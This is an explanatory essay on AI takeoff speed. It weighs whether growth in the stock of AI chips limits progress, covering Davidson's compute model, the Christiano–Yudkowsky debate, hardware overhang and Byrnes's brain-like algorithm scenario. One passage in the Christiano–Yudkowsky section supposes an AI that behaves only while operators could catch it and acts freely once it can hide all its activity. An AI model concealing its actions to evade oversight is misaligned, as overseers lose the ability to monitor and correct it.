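# Whether accumulated computing power already drives AI progress, and what that means for takeoff speed

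## Computing stock, training compute and takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the passage from AI systems of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers have argued for close to twenty years about how long it would last and how smooth it would be, and computing power is one of the main issues. Developers make modern AI systems by running learning algorithms over enormous amounts of data on specialised chips. These chips last for several years and sales keep growing, so they accumulate. By the time anyone builds a human-level system, the world will own a great deal of hardware that could run copies of it or train its successor. People who accept the same chip counts disagree about whether this hardware would make the rest of takeoff quick.

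### Stock, additions and training runs

Writers on AI use the word "compute" for at least three quantities. The *computing stock* is the total capacity of the AI chips in place at a given time. *Computing additions* are the capacity added to the stock in a given period, usually a year. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one model. "Compute tripled last year" could refer to any of these, and they can grow at quite different rates.

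The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The capacity of a large fleet of mixed chips is easier to express in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

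The "16-bit" matters because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves. Many counts of the world's AI chips come from *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It converts chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. But comparisons between chips and the human brain usually use 16-bit figures. The count of H100e is about the same in either format, but a million H100e is about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. All conversions below use the 16-bit figure.

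These are also peak speeds from specification sheets. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and *utilisation* is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1.5 million H100e for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

1.5 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The fleet in this example is large but plausible. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists as the largest in the world, has an expansion target of about 1.4 million H100e.

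Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100e. Some were still in crates or unfinished data centers. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running by then; if they take six, about 12 million were. If 16 million were running, the example run would use a little under a tenth of the world's working AI chips for a hundred days.

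The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e arrived that year. If annual additions then stayed at 13 million, the stock would still grow by 65% in the next year and by 39% in the year after. The stock can therefore keep growing fast for quite a while even if spending on chips is flat. Training compute can grow faster than the stock only as long as developers can keep claiming a larger share of it.

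Even within a single company, most chips are used for work other than training the next flagship model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development and *inference* (running finished models for users). At least in 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million H100e could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A company can therefore multiply its computing power without scaling up its largest training run by the same factor.

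### Scaling laws, software progress and effective compute

A *scaling law* is an empirical relationship between the resources used to train a model and the model's quality. Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text, and their *loss* measures how far off the predictions are. When researchers train a series of ever larger models, the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = E + k/Cᵃ. Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponent a is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times would remove about 21%. Each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor again, which is why people in the field count progress in factors of ten. Scaling laws are of limited use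 for predicting takeoff because they predict only loss, and nobody knows at what loss a model could do a scientist's job.

The curve itself can shift through *software progress*, an improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that yields the same capability from less computing. For example, training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, and in 2022 researchers found a better balance between the two, which gave better models for the same compute. An Epoch AI essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of training compute but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Software progress also takes effect sooner than hardware progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can put a better AI system to work on further research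 almost at once, whereas better chips typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. At that rate, the run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP above would count as 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. This simple multiplication works only if better software improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, and sometimes it doesn't. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Improvements whose benefit grows with training compute are called *scale-dependent innovations*, and they make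 it harder to separate the contribution of software from that of hardware.

Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem because it saves compute without advancing the frontier. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. But a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass that model's ability with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research labour that a fixed set of chips can supply, measured in researcher-equivalents. Below, the phrase always refers to training.

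### Takeoff speed

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

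The same takeoff can be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Suppose a laboratory builds human-level AI and then needs twenty-five years to reach superintelligence, while regulation and high running costs keep the systems out of most workplaces. World output grows at 3% a year throughout, or about 13% over any four years. Then superintelligence arrives and output doubles within a year. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition because it took twenty-five years, but fast by Christiano's because no four-year doubling of output came before the one-year doubling.

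The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could advance gradually and still barely affect GDP until it was about to transform the economy. A commenter replied with an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. When the two are equal, the economy will double over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 as large, or a little over 1% of human output. Total output has therefore almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. This takeoff counts as slow under the test, though few people living through it would call it that, since AI goes from about 1% of human output to matching it in four years and the whole economy doubles in the fifth.

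Other authors measure takeoff between different start and end points. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, reasoning that the bigger disagreement is about the period before human level. Davidson's simulations give a median of about three years, with a best guess of less than one more year to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from an "Automated Coder", which could replace an AI project's whole coding staff, and ends at a system whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts at the same point but ends earlier, at AI that dominates top human experts, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years for that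 period at full speed. This estimate does not conflict with Davidson's three years, because the two cover different periods.

The choice of endpoint can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

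Some of the confusion comes from the word "slow", which many writers have used to mean "smooth". *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* objects to calling a three-year takeoff "slow", and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that if AI systems help to build their successors all along the way, a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than one in which AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. In what follows, "fast" and "slow" refer to the calendar time from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, while "gradual" and "sudden" refer to whether progress comes in many small steps or one large jump.

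### Overhang

The meaning of "hardware overhang", or "compute overhang", is even less clear. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when the author asked some friends what the phrase meant, they gave several answers. The most common was that *enough hardware for human-level AI already exists*, which is the claim that comparisons with the brain bear on most directly. The same piece calls this claim useless because, with good enough methods, a developer could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the claim has no content until someone says which methods. That objection seems right but incomplete. A commenter reasonably replied that the idea can be stated as the probability that one or a few easy-to-find insights would let someone build such a system with far less compute than today's largest runs use.

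AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the phrase for a situation in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system already exists when someone finishes the software, so one system soon becomes many. If the software is finished while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare. Many copies could run at once because training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy. If one copy needed ten H100e, the 1.5 million H100e that had trained the model could run 150,000 copies as soon as training ended.

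*Taboo “compute overhang”* leans towards another meaning, that *developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs*. On this reading, the relevant quantity is how much hardware a laboratory could use if it wanted to, rather than the world total. The world could have enough chips to run a million copies of a system while no developer could train a model ten times larger, because the chips are in scattered buildings and contracted to other companies.

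Here, a hardware overhang means that much more computing power exists than the best AI system uses, so new software could quickly use far more of it. That use could be more copies or larger training runs, and the chips may already be busy with other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was busy ranking posts, generating images or serving other companies' models. Those chips are part of an overhang only if a developer with better software could quickly get access to them. The claim that existing chips would suffice for human-level AI is separate. It could be true without an overhang if the best system already used most of the chips its developer could quickly get.

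### The question

Once AI reaches roughly human-level ability, will it keep improving only about as fast as additions to the computing stock allow, or can better software carry it far beyond human level much sooner, on the chips that exist at that point?

One answer is that capability follows computing power and developers already use about as much of it as they can get, so takeoff will be gradual. Another is that current software uses hardware inefficiently, so a new algorithm could exploit a large hardware overhang at once and make takeoff sudden. A third is that AI systems that take over AI research will improve AI software at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware, a *software intelligence explosion*, which could make takeoff fast without new chips or a single breakthrough.

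## The view that capability follows computing power, so takeoff is gradual

People who expect a gradual takeoff usually argue that AI capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and that developers already spend heavily to use whatever hardware they can get. A weaker version of any powerful system needs less compute and is still worth a lot of money, so somebody will build it first. On this view, the world will have had weaker versions for a while by the time the powerful one arrives, and unused chips won't make a large jump in capability possible.

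### Sutton's essay on computation

Much of the confidence in computing power goes back to Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. For example, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game.

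Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The amount available hardly changes over a single research project, so building in human expertise looks like the only way to do better. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and by then a method that can use the extra computation has probably overtaken one that can't.

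"The Bitter Lesson" is about which AI methods succeed, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff would be. The claim that ability rises smoothly rests on scaling laws, which are smooth for loss but don't predict when a model could do a given job. Sutton also observes that researchers tend to work as though the supply of computation were fixed. This counts slightly against the gradual view, because hardware could pile up faster than researchers use it. (Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect the same buildup during one.) The gradual view therefore assumes that developers have learned Sutton's lesson and use new computing power as it becomes available.

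*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) describes conversations in which several leading developers worried that they had spent too little on computing power. Only a few months earlier, the common fear had been that they were spending too much.

### Christiano's argument

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay that people on both sides still argue about, Paul Christiano tests for a slow takeoff by asking whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He starts by observing that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build extremely capable AI, and a slightly worse version would be nearly as useful, someone will get the worse version working first. Christiano thinks this version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast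 and military capabilities almost as great as the full system would bring. If the full system could make the economy grow by 100% a year, an earlier one might make it grow by 50%.

This argument hardly involves chips, but effective compute can measure the gap between one system and the next. Suppose a system able to run a whole company took 10³⁰ FLOP to train. Someone could have trained a system with 10²⁹ FLOP a year or two earlier, and if it could do most of the same work, its developer would have been selling it. The larger system would then enter an economy that its predecessor had already changed.

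Christiano answers several arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that cruder versions of the technology will come first. In his view, a cruder AI will improve itself slowly before another can do so rapidly, and someone will have trained a cruder model before scaling one up could produce a leap. The hardest case is that humans have affected the world far more than chimpanzees have, though their brains are fairly similar. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it at every stage. He argues that technologies tend to improve smoothly on whatever measure people are trying to improve.

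Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of sudden takeoff, objected in an online discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that smooth inputs can still have sudden effects. He accepts that every system has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added rather little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance.

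Thresholds in the outside world can have the same effect. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would have good reason to behave, because its operators would still catch it, but it would be free to act once it could hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when most of the delay is bureaucratic. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can get around such obstacles, and then everything to change at once.

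Most of these examples concern the effects of capability, not its link to compute. They are a good reason to distrust world output as an early warning, but people who tracked what AI systems could do would probably still see the weaker systems coming. AlphaGo is more troubling because the jump was in ability itself. But Christiano's argument requires many people to be trying hard, and few organisations had put serious money into Go before AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, did. Christiano is not certain of his view, and has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the historical pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his probability of a fast takeoff as about one in three.

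### Davidson's model

Christiano's argument gives the order of events but not how long they take. Davidson estimates those times by treating takeoff as a distance to cross at a certain speed.

Davidson measures the distance from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could add something like $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, and by 50% the world may already have changed beyond recognition.

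Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of these tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can perform all of them. The gap is a factor of 10,000. The evidence for that number is thin, and it points in several directions:

- *Language models.* GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it 300 × 300, or about 10⁵.
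- *Brains.* In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add around 120 points, surely enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger brain corresponds to between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic.
- *Long tasks.* If AI has to practise month-long tasks in order to learn them, training gets far more expensive and the gap exceeds 10⁵.
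- *Reorganising work.* Handing part of a job to a machine is often so disruptive that AI good enough to make it worthwhile may be nearly good enough for the whole job. That would narrow the gap.

Anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10⁸ seems plausible to Davidson.

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

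When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson can estimate each one separately. All three grow faster after what Davidson calls "wake up", when investors grasp what AI is worth. From then on, world spending on AI computation doubles every three years, and the share spent on the largest run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, then faster. Software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which works out at one doubling every 2.2 years.

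The rising share contributes a factor of ten fairly quickly and then adds nothing more. The other sources of growth together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so the remaining factor of 1,000 takes seven or eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives twelve years.

This leaves out AI's own contribution to AI research. Suppose AI systems take over half of the tasks in a research field. Human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. The AI systems also do far more of their half than people did, which Davidson estimates could raise output by up to another factor of four before the human half limits it. In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. At 20% automation, the boost is at most about twofold, but at 75% it is between 4 and 64 times. Research therefore speeds up as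 AI crosses the gap, and the twelve years shrink to five.

Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, discarding combinations that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This lowered the typical gap to a factor of about 2,000. The runs also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

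A gradual takeoff can still leave people only a few years to respond, or less. Most of the simulated takeoffs that last less than a year involve no breakthrough. In these cases, the gap happens to be small, and developers cross it by moving a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson separately estimates about a 6% chance of a discontinuity around human level, meaning a single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

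Davidson's best argument for a slower takeoff is that AI took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best in chess, Go and checkers. This is some reason to doubt a model in which AI makes the same progress in most valuable work in under ten years. A partial answer is that those games attracted little investment and the programs did not speed up their own development. The range of skill among people who earn a living at a task is also much narrower than the full human range, so AI may cross it faster.

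The model also supports Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Davidson finds that if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation earlier, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. This doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people who disagree about takeoff also disagree about how hard superintelligence is to reach, so they aren't entitled to hold that difficulty fixed.

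### What has changed since 2023

Several of Davidson's inputs are out of date. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the surge of investment was still speculation when the report first came out in January 2023. The surge began almost at once. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year. Davidson had expected the surge to start when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth around $3 trillion a year by the arithmetic above, but it started when the whole AI market was worth at most $100 billion.

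Hardware has also grown much faster than Davidson assumed. If spending and FLOP per dollar each double every three years, the computing power that developers buy doubles every eighteen months. The actual stock of computing power tripled in 2025, doubling every seven or eight months. If the largest training run grew at the same pace, and software improved only as fast as Davidson assumed, effective compute would rise about fourfold a year and cross a 10,000-fold gap in six and a half years without automation. In Davidson's simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which would very roughly reduce those six and a half years to two and a half.

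However, there is now less room to move more chips into one run. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest run's share of world computing power could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A run on 1.5 million H100e, like the one in the earlier example, would use about a tenth of the world's working AI chips while it lasted, so its share could grow only about tenfold more. The very short takeoffs in the simulations depend heavily on this kind of growth, so they now look less likely to happen that way.

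The most important input in Davidson's analysis is the estimate that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, which now looks too high. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes 2026 as the year in which AI seems to be starting to speed up its own development. If software efficiency has doubled every year since 2020, even a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to only about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 software. That is hundreds of times less than the 10³² FLOP at which Davidson expected AI to manage a fifth of cognitive tasks. Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work, but probably not by enough to explain this gap.

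One likely reason is that models now spend much more computation on each problem. Davidson knew of an experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In the report, this extra computation is an optional extension that brings full automation forward by about five years. Newman describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that work for minutes or hours on a single request. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a typical requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

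### From spare capacity to scarcity

Newman attributes the growth of the past few years to an "overhang" of existing resources that AI developers could draw on at once. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. A vast amount of text already existed in digital form, and most office work already took place on computers. By Newman's figures, AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. Growing 1,000-fold in a little over four years means doubling about every five months on average, so growth must have been faster at the beginning.

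This differs from a hardware overhang as defined earlier, because the reserve was factories that could make AI chips, not finished chips that better software could take over. Companies needed years to use up that capacity and build data centers, and AI improved in the meantime. So far, that fits the gradual view well.

The reserve is now running low. A software engineer with a team of agents can use more computation in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Demand has outgrown supply, and AI companies are tightening usage limits. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling, as expected for ageing hardware, but have recently begun to rise sharply. This is good evidence that few chips sit idle, although it doesn't show that the software on them is efficient. AI is also taking up more of the factories' capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI takes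 just under 60% of this year's output from N3, one of the most advanced manufacturing processes. If AI took all of it, output for AI would rise by about 70%, less than one doubling.

People who agree that capability follows computing power still make different forecasts. Some expect growth to stay rapid. In Davidson's simulations, AI helps design chips and raises economic output, which pays for more chips, so hardware growth speeds up as takeoff proceeds. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI does contribute to its own development, but that this won't produce a fast takeoff.

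Others expect progress to slow once growth in the supply of chips slows. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share of the world's computing power for a few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. Newman cites the common view that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, at which point it can no longer grow by taking capacity from other products. New factories take two to three years to build, and chip suppliers have been slow to expand. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that five large cloud companies raised their combined capital spending by 190%, to $677 billion, while their hardware suppliers raised theirs by only 45%, to $223 billion.

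The two forecasts differ greatly even if nothing else changes. If the stock triples every year and software improves as Davidson assumed, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes six and a half years. If the stock doubles only every three years, it takes about seventeen. Faster software narrows the difference. If efficiency doubles every year, the gap takes five years to cross under the first forecast and ten under the second. Automation would shorten all of these times, and by more if it comes before the chip shortage takes effect.

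Newman expects a shortage of chips to slow progress but not stop it, because companies are building new factories and developers keep getting more out of each chip. AI may also take over enough of the research to make up for the shortage, in which case capability would no longer follow the supply of chips.

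## The view that unused computing power could make takeoff sudden

Rising rents for old chips suggest that few sit idle, but chips in use can still run inefficient software. People who expect a hardware overhang to make takeoff sudden think today's software may achieve only a small fraction of what the hardware allows. If so, one better algorithm could be worth as much as several years of new chips, and developers might be able to install it within weeks.

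### The argument

The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Computing Overhang* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) for the idea. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) explains how an overhang could come about. If computing power keeps doubling on schedule while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find, then the longer the search takes, the more cheap hardware there will be when it succeeds. People could then copy the AI across that hardware until AIs outnumbered humans, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

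For this to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Present algorithms use hardware far less well than is possible.
2. Somebody finds a much better one, and finds it after the hardware has piled up.
3. Whoever finds it can quickly move a large part of the computing stock over to it.
4. The new system is cheap enough to run that many fast copies appear at once.

The easiest of these claims to believe is that present algorithms waste hardware. Software keeps improving, and each improvement is evidence that the same chips could already have done more. Moving the existing stock of chips to better software is harder. A developer can change the software on its own chips almost immediately, but even the five largest developers together probably have less than half of all working computing power.

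The number of copies that can run depends on how much compute each one needs, and a better algorithm may reduce that by much less than it reduces training compute. In the earlier example, 1.5 million H100e could run 150,000 copies of the model they had trained, at ten H100e each. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. If a new algorithm cut training compute 1,000-fold by shrinking both by the same factor, the model would be about 32 times smaller, and the same chips could run nearly 5 million copies. If the whole saving came from needing less data, they could still run only 150,000.

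The timing is the most doubtful part of this view. Researchers have found better algorithms throughout the history of AI, and each one used up some of the overhang. A sudden takeoff requires a very large part of the overhang to remain until the end.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the speed of takeoff into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

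*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Nobody has units for either, so the formula can't produce a forecast. But it does show that takeoff could be fast either because a great deal of effort goes into improving the system or because the system is easy to improve.

Bostrom illustrates growing effort with a system whose ability doubles every 18 months while outsiders do the work. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own improvement as they do, and its contribution keeps growing with its ability. From that point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system's ability grows a thousandfold within 18 months. The example needs no spare hardware, but it generously assumes that recalcitrance falls in exact proportion as the system gets better.

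An overhang is a reason to expect low recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, lists several reasons a human-level system could be easy to improve. It might lack only one last insight, it might quickly learn far more by reading the whole internet, or its developer might buy more computers.

One commenter on the notes asked why any of this would still be unused. A system that can read very fast will presumably have read most of the internet before it reaches human level, and if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the project will already be using a lot of it. This is more or less what happened. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level, and they now buy chips by the hundred thousand. Bostrom allowed for this possibility, noting that a program that already needs a supercomputer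 is much harder to scale up than one that runs on a single PC, which could have a thousand times more hardware for about a million dollars. So the overhang argument now depends mainly on the missing insight.

### Byrnes's scenario

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for such an insight. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence with any amount of computing power. Byrnes thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and offers the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. The cortex is a fairly uniform sheet of around 100 million repeating units, and its design has to fit into a rather small genome. With that same design, unmodified, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works,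 but none has led to a program that can do what a person can.

Byrnes guesses that a method of this kind would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models took in 2022, and that a human-level system could run at human speed on about one gaming graphics card. The largest training runs of 2022 took around 10²⁵ FLOP, so this method would need about 10²². At 40% utilisation, about 20 H100e could do that in two weeks, which is roughly how long Byrnes expects training to take. The fleet in the earlier example is more than 70,000 times larger than those 20 H100e.

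Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take only zero to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, AI systems do millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most about two years, and at the low end, a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

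Byrnes expects the gap to be this small because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess without studying human games. It took a lot of work to get that kind of program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to get it far beyond that. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful. And because language models can already do so much, the new method would attract little money or attention until it could do things they can't.

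In Bostrom's terms, most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think improvement will get harder but effort will grow even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to become easy.

Christiano's arguments suggest that developers could use speed, copying and larger scale to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level, so those advantages would not all arrive afterwards. Byrnes replies that they can't make up for every missing ingredient. A slow takeoff would require a weakness that takes a long time to fix but doesn't stop the system from doing impressive work, and Byrnes can't see what that would be.

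The challenge is fair, but it has possible answers. Language models also have a fairly simple core, and it took years of engineering to make them useful. Researchers could combine a brain-like method with imitation of human text, or with an existing language model, and get something useful well before superintelligence. Byrnes considers the long run of improvements to language models a special case, caused by their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute. He may be right, but nobody can check this until a working alternative exists.

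### A thousandfold gain in one step

Suppose a new algorithm reduced the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of 1,000. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is about its recent pace, the time it would take to get the same effect from hardware and spending is

log 1,000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3 years

The typical gap to full automation in Davidson's simulations is a factor of about 2,000, so this one discovery would cover most of it. At the pace of software progress Davidson assumed, ordinary improvements would take 22 years to add up to as much. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects software alone to yield a factor of 10 to 1,000 before further progress has to wait for new hardware, with something like a hundredfold gain over six to twelve months. A hundredfold gain equals 2.9 years of growth in training compute. Gaining that much within a year would be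 very fast, but it would not happen in a single step.

The gain can arrive in one step only if it is indivisible. If it consists of ten separate improvements that each double efficiency, researchers will find and use them at different times, and progress will look much as it does now.

The new algorithm also has to have stayed hidden from many well-funded people. Byrnes concedes that this is rare for technologies with enormous profit potential, but points to wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, both of which somebody could have invented much earlier. Byrnes also cites the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes expects people to find the new algorithm, using language models only as research aids, as they use search engines. If AI systems find it instead, they will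 probably be doing much of the world's AI research by then, and the jump will start from a higher level. Byrnes replies that the danger lies in the world after the discovery, whoever makes it.

Finally, the full gain has to be available almost immediately. The overhang argument is stronger on this point than it may seem. In the experiments on the Transformer described earlier, its advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose by a factor of 30. If that trend continued, which two data points are weak evidence for, the advantage would reach 1,000-fold at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny run by today's standards. Nobody experienced this as a jump, because developers took years to scale up. But developers can now train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, so a new design with the same property could deliver its whole advantage as soon as somebody got a large run to work.

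Getting a large run to work could still take a while. Engineers have spent years optimizing AI chips for the arithmetic that current models need, and a brain-like method might run poorly on them.

### Old chess computers with new software

Chess is one of the few fields where people have measured an overhang after the fact. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search, then used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and an approximate year.

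The chess program Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 Elo points on 2019 hardware. A lead of 400 points means scoring about ten times as much as the opponent. At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850, the same as world champion Garry Kasparov's. A 486 desktop PC from 1994 could run 70 million instructions per second. IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 with Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. With better software, an ordinary PC could have done it three years earlier. In the 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke gives Stockfish about 3,000 points on a typical 1997 PC. Hippke puts the overhang at a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000.

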